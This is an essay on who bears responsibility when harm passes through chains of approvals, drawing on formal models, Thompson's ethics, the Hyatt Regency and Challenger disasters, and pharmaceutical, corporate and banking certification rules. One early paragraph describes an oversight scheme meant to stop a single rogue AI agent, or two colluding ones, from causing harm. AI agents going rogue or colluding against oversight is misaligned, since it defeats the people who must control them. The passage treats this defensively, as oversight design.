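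In some procedures, though, who is responsible depends on the order in which people act. Jiang and Naumov imagine three dancers, one woman and two men, whose team avoids disqualification if the woman and at least one of the men wear the same colour. If she dresses first, both men see her choice and either could match it, so both are responsible for a failure. If she dresses last, she can always match one of them, so she alone is responsible. A company can sometimes make one person responsible in the same way, by having that person act after everyone whose choices they need to know.

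### Making several people responsible on purpose

Mohsen and Naumov (August 2026) treat shared responsibility as a goal. They define peer k-oversight as a property of procedures in which at least k agents are responsible for every harmful outcome. They consider systems of several AI agents in which a company might not trust any single agent. If, for every harm, two agents could each have prevented it, one rogue agent cannot cause harm alone. With three such agents, two cannot cause harm by colluding. The idea is close to separation of duty in information security, which requires different people to carry out the crucial steps of a process.

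Their main theorem is that if some division of control over a procedure's decisions achieves k-oversight, then some division among only k agents does too. In one of their examples, six factories stand among three lakes, with each factory bordering two lakes and each lake bordering four factories. Each factory must dump its waste into one of its two lakes, and the fish in a lake die only if all four factories choose it. Control of the factories can be divided among three agents, two factories each, so that two agents are responsible whenever fish die. Dividing control between two agents, three factories each, can achieve the same result.

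The proof counts how many wrong moves separate each point in a procedure from harm. For a spoiled batch in the factory's full chain, the file at the first desk is three wrong signatures from harm, at the second desk two, and at the third one. The method assigns each level of this count to a different agent. A single move can lower the count by at most one, and there is always a move that doesn't lower it. The procedure can therefore reach harm only if every agent makes a wrong move at her own level, so each could have prevented it.

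By the same count, the chain does much worse when the batch is good and patients need it. One wrong refusal by any approver is enough to withhold it. The chain leaves nobody responsible when the first or second approver refuses, and no reassignment of the three signatures could make two people responsible for every wrong refusal. Making even one person responsible every time would require giving all three signatures to the same person. Mohsen and Naumov suggest that future work could require more oversight for more serious harms. A company that fears shipping a bad batch more than withholding a good one has in effect chosen to do this.

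Their algorithm finds a suitable division of control or shows that none exists, and its running time grows manageably with the size of the procedure's full diagram. That diagram is small enough to draw by hand for three approvers, but it can become enormous when many people take part. Jiang and Naumov proved that if a procedure is written as a compact formula instead, checking it for shared responsibility or gaps in responsibility is so hard that an efficient general method almost certainly does not exist.

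Naumov co-wrote both the theorem that treats shared responsibility as a defect and the proposal to require it. The two are mathematically consistent but address different worries. Naumov and Tao worry that people who share responsibility will blame one another or leave the job to somebody else, while Mohsen and Naumov worry that a single agent will fail. Which worry matters more depends on how much people slack off when they share responsibility, and neither paper models effort.

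The volunteer's dilemma shows why that omission matters. When five signatures are all binding, each approver is responsible for every bad release, because each could have stopped it. But each also has reason to hope that someone else will read the file, and in the example above there is a 5.6% chance that nobody does. A company can keep all five vetoes and still assign each part of the file to a particular reader.

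## Who is to blame when everyone signed?

When a sign-off chain lets something harmful through, several of the people who signed are usually to blame, each for a particular failing and few for all of the harm. Thompson took roughly this position in his 1980 article on public officials. The position fits a chain of vetoes even better than the loose government decisions he had in mind, because each approver could have stopped the outcome. It is harder to apply when an approver had good reason to rely on a specialist, or when everyone did decent work under a bad procedure.

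### Blaming the top and blaming everyone

People already had two answers to this question in 1980, and Thompson thought both were wrong. The hierarchical answer, which he associated with the sociologist Max Weber, is to blame whoever is highest in the chain of authority. The head of the medicine company would then be responsible for the spoiled batch, and the three people who skipped page 140 would not. Unsigned student notes on the article, archived as Wikisum's *Thompson*, summarize his objections. Superiors control their subordinates only imperfectly, so it is wrong to hold them morally responsible for whatever their subordinates do. Politicians also accept "full responsibility" rather easily, because doing so cuts the inquiry short and does them little harm. The archive's owner does not vouch for the notes, but they match Thompson's later writing where the two overlap.

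The collective answer is that the process was so complex that everybody in it is equally responsible, or that only the organisation is. Thompson objects that this erases distinctions people are right to make. Dobel (1988), in *Personal Responsibility and Public Integrity*, a review of a later book by Thompson, lists several that Thompson defends. Someone who fought a policy is less responsible than someone who pushed it. People with more knowledge or more means to act are more responsible than people with less, and those whose office required them to know or act are responsible if they didn't. If the laboratory head had objected to the batch for a week before giving in, collective blame would treat her the same as a colleague who never opened the file.

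In a 2014 article, Thompson argues that organisations should sometimes be fined, whether or not they are moral agents, and notes that individual members suffer many of the consequences anyway. He objects to punishing only the organisation, because that treats its members as either all equally guilty or all excused, which weakens each person's incentive to do better.

### Cause and will

His alternative is to apply the standard test to each person separately, looking first at cause and then at ignorance and compulsion. Dobel quotes him calling the test of cause "deliberately weak". A person passes it if the outcome would not have happened without what she did or failed to do, and any number of people can pass it at once. Passing does not make her the main cause, or responsible for everything that followed.

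The student notes criticize Thompson for never explaining what makes something a cause, and the test is indeed weak enough to count a great many people as causes. The technician who repaired the label printer that morning is a cause of the shipment, since without labels the batch would have stayed in the factory. We therefore have to decide who is responsible mainly by asking about ignorance and compulsion. These also come in degrees, since someone can be partly ignorant or under some pressure, whereas the test of cause gives only a yes or no on whether the batch would have shipped without her act.

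Being precise about what a person is responsible for helps in assigning blame. Thompson's 2017 chapter gives the example of an oil spill. Perhaps nobody caused the environmental harm on a strict test, but investigators are more likely to be able to name who failed to take the usual precautions when drilling the well. In the factory, no single person brought about the harm to the patients, but one person may still have had the job of comparing the cold store's log with the permitted range and not done it.

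People also remain responsible for what they did in earlier jobs. Dobel recounts Thompson's verdict on Abe Beame, mayor of New York during a fiscal crisis. Beame was hardly to blame for what he had to do as mayor to control the crisis. But he had earlier been the city's controller and budget director, so he carried a large share of the blame for the accounting practices that led to it. A quality director who wrote the cold-store procedure in a previous job could likewise be more to blame for the batch than her signature alone would make her.

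### What the signers might say

Much of Thompson's article examines the excuses officials give. The best known is that someone else would have done it anyway. In an organisation this is often true, because officials are replaceable. Thompson answers that if the excuse works for one person, it works for all the others, and then nobody is responsible. He therefore also counts an act as a cause if it would have been necessary had no other sufficient act been present.

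The extension is unnecessary when each approver has a veto. The batch could not ship without all three signatures, so a director is wrong to say that it would have gone out anyway. In the formal models, this power to refuse gives all three approvers counterfactual responsibility. The director's excuse is stronger if the company would have replaced her with someone more willing to sign. But her replacement could say the same about the next person, so the argument again leaves nobody responsible.

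According to the student notes, Thompson might accept the excuse if the harm is small, or if it comes with a justification such as "someone else would have done worse". His example is Kurt Gerstein, a Nazi officer who stayed in his post to keep it from someone who would do more harm. An approver who signs a doubtful batch to keep her job would need to point to worse batches she has stopped by staying.

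Because each signature was equally necessary, the three signers can't be ranked by how much they contributed. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Moral Responsibility* contrasts Joel Feinberg's view that members of a loose group share responsibility according to their contributions with Michael Zimmerman's view that nearly every participant in a group wrong is fully responsible for it. In Zimmerman's example, several people push a boulder off a cliff onto a vehicle, and an extra participant does not make the others less responsible, as with the two assassins who shot the mayor. For three approvers who each have a veto, the two views give much the same result, so any difference in blame has to come from what each person knew and could reasonably have done.

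Another excuse is "it's not my job". Thompson accepts it when someone's office is remote from the events. An approver can't use this excuse for the release itself, but she may be able to use it for page 140 if the procedure didn't assign her that page. If the procedure assigned page 140 to nobody, all three approvers can use the excuse, and the blame shifts towards whoever wrote the procedure.

Advisers say that they only advised and someone else decided. In legal terms, they are claiming that the approver's decision was a *novus actus interveniens*, a later act that breaks the line of causation from an earlier one. According to the notes' summary, Thompson thinks this excuse is sometimes good, depending on how much influence the adviser had. Suppose a consultant assures the quality director that nine warm hours do no damage to this drug. If the director could have judged the claim herself,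 the decision was largely hers. If she couldn't, her signature added little, and the consultant bears most of the blame for the mistake. So the adviser's excuse gets weaker as the director's reliance becomes more reasonable.

The statistician who sent a worried note is in a different position because she advised against the release. But Thompson thinks that people who know of a wrong and lack the power to stop it should try to persuade those who can. Dobel's example is Ernst Fitzgerald, an Air Force budget analyst who exposed cost overruns on the C-5A transport plane and carried on after he was harassed and transferred. By that standard, the statistician's note to one of the three approvers is a start, but she might also have written to the other two.

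Approvers most often plead ignorance. Negligent ignorance is no excuse, so much depends on the standard for negligence, and Thompson's is demanding. In his view, it is enough that an executive should have known that a kind of mistake was likely, for instance because people had strong incentives to finish quickly, even if she could not have foreseen a particular subordinate's act. The quality director did not need to predict a cold-store failure on that night, because she should have known that cold stores fail and busy people skip logs. The same reasoning applies to the loafing that psychologists have measured. A manager who knows that people sometimes ease off when a colleague also checks cannot be very surprised when two of her approvers do so.

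Finally, officials say they had no choice. Thompson borrows Aristotle's example of a sea captain who must throw the cargo overboard or lose the ship. Officials who make this excuse usually mean that somebody else set the range of options. They are still responsible for choosing among them, and a fair judgment has to specify which options were realistic. The director with fourteen files due by Friday could have signed them all unread, or read six properly and told the company that eight would be late. The second option might have had bad consequences for her, and whoever gave her fourteen files shares the blame for that.

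### When relying on a specialist is a good excuse

Since specialists cannot redo one another's work, some ignorance in a chain is unavoidable. Thompson's rule about negligence can be turned into conditions for reasonable reliance. Trusting someone else's check excuses an approver if all of these are true:

1. The procedure, or the nature of the subject, leaves the question to the other person.
2. She has grounds for thinking that the other person is competent and free to report bad news.
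3. She knows that the other person did the check on this item, and roughly what it covered.
4. Nothing she saw, or would have seen by doing her own part, pointed to trouble.
5. She passed on anything she knew that the other person needed.

In the United States, Delaware's corporation statute has a similar rule. It protects a company director who relies in good faith on an expert if she reasonably believes the matter is within the expert's competence and the company chose the expert with reasonable care. This roughly matches the first two conditions. People in a sign-off chain are most likely to break the third and fourth.

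With the spoiled batch, the quality director might say that she relied on the laboratory's results, which were genuine. But the laboratory took its samples before the cold store warmed up, so its results did not cover the nine hours, and she could have seen this by checking the dates. If all three approvers were relying on one another to read the log, each was trusting a check that no one had made.

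The first condition also distinguishes a division of labour from a double check. When the laboratory head tests the drug and the production manager reviews the manufacturing steps, each may reasonably leave the other's question alone. But a company asks two people to compare the same log with the same limits because either might miss something. The second reader cannot excuse herself by pointing to the first reader's excellent record, since the company asked her to check in case the first reader missed something.

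### Gaps in responsibility

Sometimes everyone involved has a good excuse. The teaching materials in TU Delft's *The Problem of Many Hands* describe a promising new material that turns out to cause cancer when it comes into contact with washing powder, and a cleaner dies. Four people's actions combined to cause the death, but none of them seems responsible for it. The same is true of the stopper story, in which a supplier changed the rubber and the batch file had no page on stoppers.

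van de Poel, Nihlén Fahlquist and colleagues (2011), in *The Problem of Many Hands*, define the problem as a gap in the distribution of responsibility that is morally objectionable. Whether a gap is objectionable depends, they argue, on why we want to hold someone responsible in the first place. That question has different answers depending on whether the obstacle is knowledge, control or fairness.

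In the Delft and stopper stories, knowledge is missing. This gap is harmless if the aim is to punish people who deserve it, because nobody does, but it is serious if the aim is to prevent a second death, because no one has the job of finding out what the new rubber does. The book by van de Poel and his co-authors sorts the senses of responsibility in a similar way. As the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews article explains, three of its five senses look back (accountability, blameworthiness and liability), while responsibility as an obligation or a virtue looks forward. A chain can therefore need somebody to be responsible for preventing future harm even when nobody is to blame for what has already happened.

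When no individual could have prevented a harm, their lack of control makes it hard to blame any of them. *Being implicated*, a paper on guilt over shared outcomes, describes a man pinned under a beam after an earthquake. Three passers-by, unaware of one another, each hear him and walk on. Two of them together could have lifted the beam, but one could not, so no single person's indifference explains his death. Yet it seems right to be indignant with all three about it. This difficulty doesn't arise when an approver with a veto signs off on a bad release, because she could have stopped it alone. Van de Poel and Sand raise a harder version for new technologies, whose risks may be impossible to know until they materialize. An approver can still refuse such a product, but she cannot control a danger nobody has discovered.

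Fairness is the obstacle when we can find somebody to hold responsible, and doing so might be useful, but she does not deserve it. Holding the quality director responsible for the stoppers could frighten other directors into asking about suppliers, but it would punish her for a gap in a procedure that she may have had no power to change. Van de Poel's book suggests involving people in drawing up the procedures that distribute responsibility, so that they can agree on what is fair. The Notre Dame reviewer doubts that this would work, because people with different moral theories may disagree about what is fair.

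### Can a group be at fault when no member is?

One way to close a responsibility gap is to blame the group itself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Collective Responsibility* traces the debate over whether this makes sense. H. D. Lewis wrote in 1948 that only individuals bear moral responsibility, and called collective responsibility "barbarous". Later critics are usually milder, but many agree that blame requires an intention or a faulty choice, and that a group has no mind to form either.

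Defenders reply that we blame groups all the time and can't always translate this into blame for particular people. David Cooper pointed out that a sports club or a nation stays the same while its members change. Peter French added that some statements are true only of groups, since no individual can disband or lose a football match as a team does. He also distinguished a loose collection of people from an organisation with procedures for making decisions, and held that only the organisation can have a responsibility that does not reduce to that of its members. Margaret Gilbert thinks a group has an intention when its members are jointly committed to intending something as a body.

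French's distinction matters for sign-off chains. Three approvers in one company belong to an organisation whose management can change the approval procedure. Approvers from separate firms linked only by contracts may be closer to a loose collection. *What in the World Is Collective Responsibility?* argues that such collections have no responsibility beyond that of the individuals in them. If that is right, a gap in responsibility is harder to fill when the approvers work for different firms.

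The philosopher Philip Pettit goes further and argues that a group can be responsible for an outcome when none of its members is. His argument relies on how votes on separate questions combine. Suppose the factory releases a batch if, on each of three questions, at least two of the three approvers answer yes.

| Approver | Made correctly? | Passed its tests? | Stored cold enough? | Would she release it? |
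|---|---|---|---|---|
| Production manager | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Laboratory head | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Quality director | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | Yes | The rule releases it |

All three would refuse the batch, but the procedure releases it. If each gave honest and reasonable answers, it is hard to say which of them did wrong. Pettit would hold the group responsible.

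Braham and van Hees (2009), in *An Anatomy of Moral Responsibility*, call such conclusions too quick. The table shows why, since each approver knew her own verdict on the batch and could have protested that the procedure ignored it. The dispute matters beyond philosophy because, according to *Responsibility Voids and Cooperation*, writers have used these "responsibility voids" to justify holding corporations responsible, arguing that otherwise nobody would answer for the harm.

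An ordinary veto on the whole batch rules out this kind of void, because any of the three would have refused. The void can return if each approver ticks a box only for her own subject and the company releases the batch once every box is ticked. Each might be satisfied with her own part but doubt a colleague's, and the form gives her nowhere to say so. A more common result is what Braham and van Hees call fragmented responsibility, in which different people are responsible for different features of one outcome. The production manager might be responsible for the warm cold store and the laboratory head for testing too early, while nobody is responsible for the combination.

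### Who looks after the procedure?

The political scientist Mark Bovens reached a position close to Thompson's in *The Quest for Responsibility* (1998), which compares ways of holding organisations to account. An outsider can hold responsible the organisation as a body, the person at the top, every member equally, or each member for her own contribution. Bovens thought the last was the most morally satisfactory. It is hard to apply because outsiders often cannot trace who contributed what. It is also demanding for employees, who need some freedom to refuse or report wrongdoing if they are to answer for going along with it.

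Thompson accepts that even after investigators have assigned everyone a fair share of blame, a great disaster can exceed the sum of the faults they found. His 2014 and 2017 articles therefore focus on the people responsible for an organisation's design. Looking for past designers raises the problem of many hands again, since dozens of people may have shaped a procedure over decades, and those who saw its defects may have lacked the power to fix them. So he proposes assigning responsibility for the future. After a failure, an inquiry should first separate individual mistakes from structural defects. The organisation should then appoint particular people to monitor its structure and change it, or recommend changes. If it fails again for a structural reason, it will be clear that those people are to blame.

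In the factory, one person's job would be to keep the batch file up to date. When the company stopped making its own stoppers, she would have had to add a page on the supplier's rubber or explain why she hadn't. Thompson says that such overseers must be independent and knowledgeable, and admits that these requirements conflict, because people learn most about an organisation from friends inside it. He also notes the irony that his remedy for the problem of many hands adds more hands. The approvers might come to rely on the overseer as they rely on one another. He answers that her duties would be more precisely defined than theirs.

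Thompson uses the official inquiry into the attacks of 11 September 2001 to show why design can't fully replace individual blame. The commission chose not to single out individuals, and one of its chairs later said that a list of culprits would have blown the commission apart. In its report, the commission blamed a "failure of imagination" and wrote that information "was not shared". A reader who wanted to redesign an agency could not tell from this who had failed to share what with whom, or why.

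### The Hyatt Regency walkways

On 17 July 1981, two suspended walkways fell onto a crowded dance in the lobby of the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, Missouri, and killed 114 people. The National Bureau of Standards, a federal laboratory, investigated the physical cause. The structural engineers had drawn the fourth-floor and second-floor walkways hanging from the same long steel rods. The rods ran from the ceiling through the upper walkway's beams to the lower walkway, and each walkway rested on its own nuts.

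The steel fabricator changed this to two sets of shorter rods. One set held the upper walkway to the ceiling, and the other hung the lower walkway from the upper one. The nuts under the upper beams now carried both walkways, which doubled the load on them. The bureau found that the original connection would have had about 60% of the strength the city's building code required, and that the connection as built had about 30%.

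Missouri's licensing board brought a case against Jack Gillum, the engineer responsible for the structural design, and Daniel Duncan, who ran the project at Gillum's firm. The engineers argued that fabricators customarily design such connections. The fabricator had assumed that the engineers' drawing showed a finished design. Neither side had calculated whether the connection would hold. The engineering firm reviewed, stamped and returned the fabricator's detailed drawings, which showed the two sets of rods. The fabricator said it had also telephoned to get the change approved, but the engineers denied receiving the call. In 1985 an administrative judge found both men guilty of gross negligence, and a state appeals court upheld the decision in 1988.

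The mistake was about whose job it was to do the calculation, and either party could have made it while working hard, so it only resembles diffusion of responsibility. The engineers' reliance on the fabricator was not reasonable, because they had no evidence that anyone had done the calculation, and the drawings they stamped showed the changed connection. The fabricator has a better case, since it sent its drawings to the licensed specialists, who approved them. But it had introduced the change, so it had more reason than anyone to ask whether the nuts could take the extra load. The proceedings could not settle how much blame it deserved, because the engineers' licensing board had no authority over steel fabricators.

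The architect's excuse is stronger. After part of the lobby's roof collapsed during construction, he asked the engineers to recheck the structure. They assured him that it was sound but had not calculated the strength of the walkway connection. By asking qualified specialists a direct question and getting a direct answer, he did about as much as the five conditions require.

Gillum is the most awkward case for Thompson. He left the review of the fabricator's drawings to Duncan, a qualified engineer, but his own seal was on the structural drawings, which made him answerable for the design under Missouri's rules. Whether he was as morally blameworthy as Duncan depends on whether he should have known that such a calculation could fall between two firms. By Thompson's standard he probably should have, because the mistake is predictable when designers leave connections for others to finish. His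 firm also testified that it had asked three times for someone to inspect the work on site and that the owner had declined to pay. This suggests that people further up the chain bore some responsibility for the procedure itself.

### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle *Challenger* broke up 73 seconds after lift-off on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber seals called O-rings had failed in the cold, letting hot gas escape through a joint in one of the booster rockets. President Reagan appointed a commission under William Rogers to investigate, and it found a chain of approvals with four levels. The contractors certified their own parts, and project managers at NASA's centres reviewed them. The manager of the shuttle programme was the third level, and the head of space flight at NASA headquarters was the fourth.

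On the evening before the launch, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, recommended against launching below 53°F (12°C), the temperature of the coldest previous launch. The forecast was far colder. Managers at the Marshall Space Flight Center, the next level up, challenged the recommendation in a conference call. During a break that Thiokol requested, one of its senior managers told the head of engineering to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Thiokol's managers then reversed the recommendation over their engineers' objections, and one of them signed a document supporting the launch. The Marshall managers did not report the dispute to the programme manager or to headquarters.

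The commission concluded that those who made the final decision did not know about Thiokol's first recommendation or the recent history of problems with the joint. It thought they would very probably not have launched had they known all the facts. Thompson's criteria give a fairly clear result for the lower levels. The engineers protested but had no veto. Thiokol's managers had a veto and knew exactly what their engineers feared, so neither ignorance nor replaceability excuses them. They could plead pressure from a major customer, which the commission accepted as the reason for their reversal, but an approver under pressure can still refuse.

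The top officials have a stronger claim to ignorance, because the procedure entitled them to rely on the levels below. But the commission also found that a briefing at headquarters in August 1985 had described the damage to the seals in enough detail to require action before the next flight. It is doubtful that anyone at headquarters who knew of that briefing met the condition of having no sign of trouble.

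Getting a concern to the decision-makers was not always enough either. On the morning of the launch, Rockwell, which built the orbiter, was worried about ice on the launch pad. Its concerns reached the programme manager, but the commission found Rockwell's recommendation so ambiguous that it was hard to tell whether the company had opposed the launch.

In *The Challenger Launch Decision* (1996), the sociologist Diane Vaughan drew on the records to trace the decision to what she called the normalisation of deviance. She rejected the popular story that managers had knowingly broken the rules to keep to a schedule. From the second shuttle flight onwards, engineers found damage to the joint's seals that the design had not predicted. Each time, they analysed it, concluded there was still a margin of safety, and recorded it as an acceptable risk through the proper procedures. Each safe return made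 further damage easier to accept. Over several years, the people who knew the joint best came to see damage that had once alarmed them as normal.

On Vaughan's account, the conference call followed the same rules. NASA's engineering culture expected recommendations to rest on numbers, and Thiokol's numbers were weak. Its charts showed hot gas getting past the seals on a flight at 53°F but also on one at 75°F, so they did not clearly tie the damage to cold. When Thiokol withdrew its objection, the Marshall managers considered the matter settled at their level and believed the reporting rules did not require them to pass it on. Vaughan also described "structural secrecy", in which information lost detail as it moved up through specialised offices and short summaries.

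Little of this involves loafing or diffusion of responsibility. Thirty-four people in three places took part in the call, and the argument lasted more than two hours. If Vaughan is right, making each of them feel more responsible would probably have changed little, since most already thought they were doing careful engineering.

Her account also weakens the commission's conclusion that top officials would have stopped the launch if they had heard the engineers' case. Headquarters had received the history of the seals in August and kept flying, so officials there might well have found the evidence as unconvincing as Marshall did. Her explanation does not by itself excuse anybody, but it makes the Marshall managers' ignorance look less negligent and shifts the question of blame to whoever was responsible for a review system in which each accepted anomaly became the baseline for the next flight.

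The commission observed that nobody had thought to invite a safety specialist to the conference call. It recommended an independent safety office reporting directly to the head of NASA, an idea similar to Thompson's later overseer. Such an office could have noticed that engineers kept accepting damage the design did not allow for. But its staff would have known less about the seals than the engineers who had grown used to the damage, and on the night before the launch they would have seen the same inconclusive charts.

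## How do high-consequence approvals put responsibility on a named person, and does it work?

Regulators usually require one identified person to sign a statement about work that many others did, and they limit how far that person may rely on the others. This settles whom to question when something goes wrong, but it may not make anyone check better. People think harder when they expect to explain their reasoning, but only under certain conditions. Studies of auditors whose names became public have conflicting results, and the official reviews of Britain's rules for senior bankers rely mostly on the opinions of the firms concerned.

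### One person certifies each batch

EU law requires a Qualified Person, a specialist with prescribed training and experience, to certify every batch of the factory's injectable medicine before it goes on the European market, so three ordinary signatures would not be enough. The European Commission's guideline for this step, *Annex 16* (2015), came into operation in April 2016. The company that holds the licence to sell the medicine keeps the ultimate responsibility for its safety and efficacy. The Qualified Person answers only for whether the particular batch complied with the law, the licence and good manufacturing practice (the EU's quality rules for drug factories).

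She certifies in a single sentence that all the manufacturing stages complied fully. She can't have watched them all, so Annex 16 lets her delegate most of the checking. She must personally make sure that the factory's own licence permits the certification, that it meets any extra national requirements, and that someone records it in a register. She must also ensure that 21 other points are met, such as complete records, test results within specification and finished investigations, but trained staff or outside firms may do that work. When she relies on them, she needs "on-going assurance that this reliance is well founded". If an outside firm audits a supplier, for instance, she should have access to the documents behind the audit and know of any finding critical to product quality before she certifies.

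Medicines often pass through several factories, and each EU manufacturing site must have at least one Qualified Person. If a second site packs the product, its Qualified Person can sign a confirmation that the packing complied, which makes them responsible for that step. The person who certifies the finished batch may take full responsibility for every stage or share it with those who gave confirmations. If they share it, they must all first agree on a document setting out who is responsible for what, including who assesses the effect of any deviation from the rules. In either case, the certifier should know about deviations that could affect compliance.

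A certifier who is asked about packing can therefore reasonably answer "I relied on my colleague" if the agreement left packing to the colleague and nothing suggested trouble. The same answer is a poor one for the nine warm hours on page 140, because the certifier should have known about them. These rules are close to the general conditions for reasonable reliance, with the advantage that the parties write down who does what before anything goes wrong.

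The rules also make the Qualified Person responsible for the stopper problem. The 21 points include the source of packaging materials, the controls on suppliers and the effect of any change in manufacturing. She might still have a good excuse if the supplier hid the new rubber despite sound controls, but she couldn't claim that nobody was responsible for checking.

The EU directive behind Annex 16 leaves discipline to the member states, so the penalty for a careless certificate depends on the country. Member states can use administrative measures or a professional code of conduct, and may suspend a Qualified Person while a case is pending.

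### Two executives vouch for the accounts

Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act in 2002, after the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom. The Securities and Exchange Commission implemented section 302 of the act with a rule, *Certification of Disclosure in Companies' Quarterly and Annual Reports*, which requires a company's chief executive and chief financial officer each to certify its reports. According to the law firm Carter Ledyard & Milburn (2020), each officer certifies that they have reviewed the report, that to their knowledge it contains no untrue statement, and that the financial information fairly presents the company's condition. Each also certifies that the company has designed controls over its disclosures.

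Officers may not change the prescribed wording even where the change looks trivial, according to the law firm Dorsey & Whitney (2002). They also can't have someone else sign under a power of attorney, a ban that remains in the eCFR, the government's online edition of federal regulations. The rules on checking are looser, since an officer may have the controls designed under his supervision, and those controls exist to bring him information from other people. He can therefore delegate nearly everything except the reading and the signing.

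How far reliance protects him depends on who brings the case. Section 906 of the act, a separate criminal provision, carries up to ten years in prison for knowingly certifying a false report and up to 20 for doing so wilfully. Prosecutors therefore have to prove what he knew. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth, was the first chief executive to stand trial under the act. All five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty to their part in an accounting fraud, but his lawyers argued that they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count. Four years later a civil judge, applying a lower standard of proof, found that he had known about the fraud and ordered him to pay nearly $2.9 billion.

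Goulston & Storrs note that a certifying officer may be directly liable in civil cases for misstatements under both the reporting rules and the anti-fraud rules. Carter Ledyard & Milburn read section 302 as implying strict liability, under which an officer could be liable without fault. But they reviewed five years of enforcement and found that the SEC was disinclined to pursue section 302 violations without underlying fraud or a significant accounting irregularity. Another section of the act allows the SEC to recover bonuses after misconduct leads a company to restate its accounts. In 2011 Maynard Jenkins, former chief executive of the car-parts retailer CSK Auto, agreed to return $2.8 million, although the SEC did not accuse him of taking part in the fraud.

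### Signatures from below

Because a chief executive can't check every ledger, many American companies have division heads and accountants sign sub-certificates before each report, vouching for their own part of the figures. Neither the Sarbanes-Oxley Act nor the SEC's rules require this, and the SEC has given no substantive guidance on it.

Sub-certificates serve two purposes, informing the executive who signs the report and protecting him, and each calls for a different form. A form on which a sales manager must list every contract with an unwritten promise attached might inform the executive well, provided someone reads the lists. If prosecutors must prove that he signed knowing the report was false, forms from subordinates reporting no problems are useful evidence of what he believed. A general assurance is enough for that, and it is quicker to sign.

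If forty managers sign the general version, the company has forty more signatures but possibly no more checks. Congress wanted two people who could not deny responsibility for the figures. The extra signatures recreate the problem of many hands one level down, because each manager can say she vouched for only one division and the chief executive can say he had forty assurances. The second-signature effect that Behnk and colleagues found among paired senders might also appear here, since the manager and the executive each know that the other must sign.

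The medicines rules already contain the remedy. A Qualified Person who confirms one stage takes responsibility for it under a written agreement, and the certifier must still know about deviations. A company could use sub-certificates the same way, each covering a stated comparison that the signer has made.

### Britain's map of responsibilities

Britain's Senior Managers regime ties responsibility to a person's job, while the other rules tie it to a document. It does not require anyone to attest that a particular product is safe or a particular figure is correct. In 2013, after the financial crisis, the Parliamentary Commission on Banking Standards complained that top bankers had escaped accountability by claiming ignorance or hiding behind collective decisions. Since 2016, each senior manager in a bank has needed a statement of responsibilities, which sets out the parts of the business they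 answer for. The regime later spread to most other financial firms.

*Part V Performance of Regulated Activities*, a part of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000, sets out the duty. A senior manager is guilty of misconduct if his firm broke a relevant requirement, he was responsible for managing the activity in which it did so, and he did not take the steps a person in his position could reasonably be expected to take to prevent it. Parliament first wrote the rule so that the manager had to prove he had taken reasonable steps. It removed that burden in May 2016, two months after the regime began, and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms' conduct, must now prove he did not.

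The FCA's *DEPP 6.2 Deciding whether to take action* lays out how the regulator approaches such cases. Investigators begin with the statement of responsibilities but also look at minutes, emails, phone recordings and how the firm worked in practice, so a manager can't escape through a badly drafted form. The FCA does not hold managers liable for other people's acts if they delegated and supervised properly. This makes "I relied on others" a possible defence, subject to several tests:

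- Delegating must have been reasonable, and the delegate must have had the competence, seniority and capacity for the task.
- The manager must have taken reasonable steps to oversee the delegate, and must have kept up an appropriate understanding of the issue.
- He should have asked for explanations, and for independent expert opinion where that was appropriate.
- If he joined in a collective decision, he must have informed himself first and taken reasonable care in contributing to it.

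The last test is directly relevant to sign-off chains because a member of a nine-person committee is judged on her own preparation, regardless of how many other members had read the papers.

The clearest case about reliance involves TSB, a British bank. Many of its customers could not use their accounts after it moved them to a new computer system in April 2018. Its supplier, SABIS, belonged to the same banking group. The Stack, a technology news site, reported the regulator's finding that eight weeks before the move, TSB had still not ensured that SABIS's arrangements for managing its own suppliers met the bank's policy. SABIS had admitted a gap in its controls, which the two companies had not fully closed by the day of the move.

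The Prudential Regulation Authority, the arm of the Bank of England that supervises banks' soundness, fined Carlos Abarca, TSB's chief information officer. According to City A.M.'s *TSB Bank’s ex-chief information officer fined more than £80,000 over IT debacle*, he had not made sure that TSB itself obtained sufficient assurance from the supplier before going ahead, and the supplier's statement that it was ready was not enough. The regulator's *Final Notice* (2023) set the penalty at £116,600 and reduced it by 30% to £81,620 because he settled early. According to the Bank of England, the joint penalty on the bank was £48.65 million, almost 600 times Abarca's fine.

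O'Connor, a commentator on financial regulation, called the Abarca fine a "relatively rare" action against an individual under the regime. Five years earlier the two regulators had fined Jes Staley, then chief executive of Barclays, £642,430 for trying to identify a whistleblower. Staley was fined for his own act, so his case shows little about holding one person responsible for a chain of other people's work.

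The regulators are now loosening the rules on recording who is responsible for what. Since April 2026 firms have had up to six months to report changes to statements of responsibilities, according to HFW's *Key update on SM&CR reforms* (2026). Travers Smith's *FCA SMCR Review* (2026) describes further changes proposed in October 2026. The FCA would stop requiring an updated statement whenever responsibilities change, and would delete most of the "prescribed responsibilities" that a firm must assign to somebody, leaving ordinary firms with three. It would also abolish the catch-all function for managers with "other overall responsibility", which Abarca held, according to Norton Rose Fulbright. Those managers' duties would pass to the remaining senior managers. Some of these changes depend on a bill that was still in the Commons on 27 November, according to the UK Parliament's *Financial Services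 and Markets Bill [HL]* (2026).

Managers would still have a legal duty to take reasonable steps, including those whose appointments the firm would only notify to the regulators. But the accountable person could end up further from the work. A&O Shearman's *The End Of Certification?* (2026) describes plans to allow more delegation and layered management, partly to help firms reallocate the abolished roles. If a bank merged the chief information officer's duties with those of the chief operating officer, the regulator would still have a named person to hold responsible, but that person would be relying on one more person.

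### The engineer's seal

American states license professional engineers, and an engineer who seals a drawing accepts professional responsibility for it. The details vary by state. Missouri's statute treats the seal as equivalent to a signature. An engineer there may seal only documents that she prepared or whose preparation she personally supervised, and she is personally responsible for their contents even if someone else drafted them.

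The engineer can delegate calculations and drawing to people she supervises, but she can't stamp finished work by people she doesn't supervise. A licensing board can discipline her for this practice, known as plan stamping, even if the design is sound. For large projects, the code of ethics of the National Society of Professional Engineers has a rule much like the one for medicines made at several sites. One engineer may coordinate the whole project and seal its documents, provided that the qualified engineers who prepared each technical part have sealed it.

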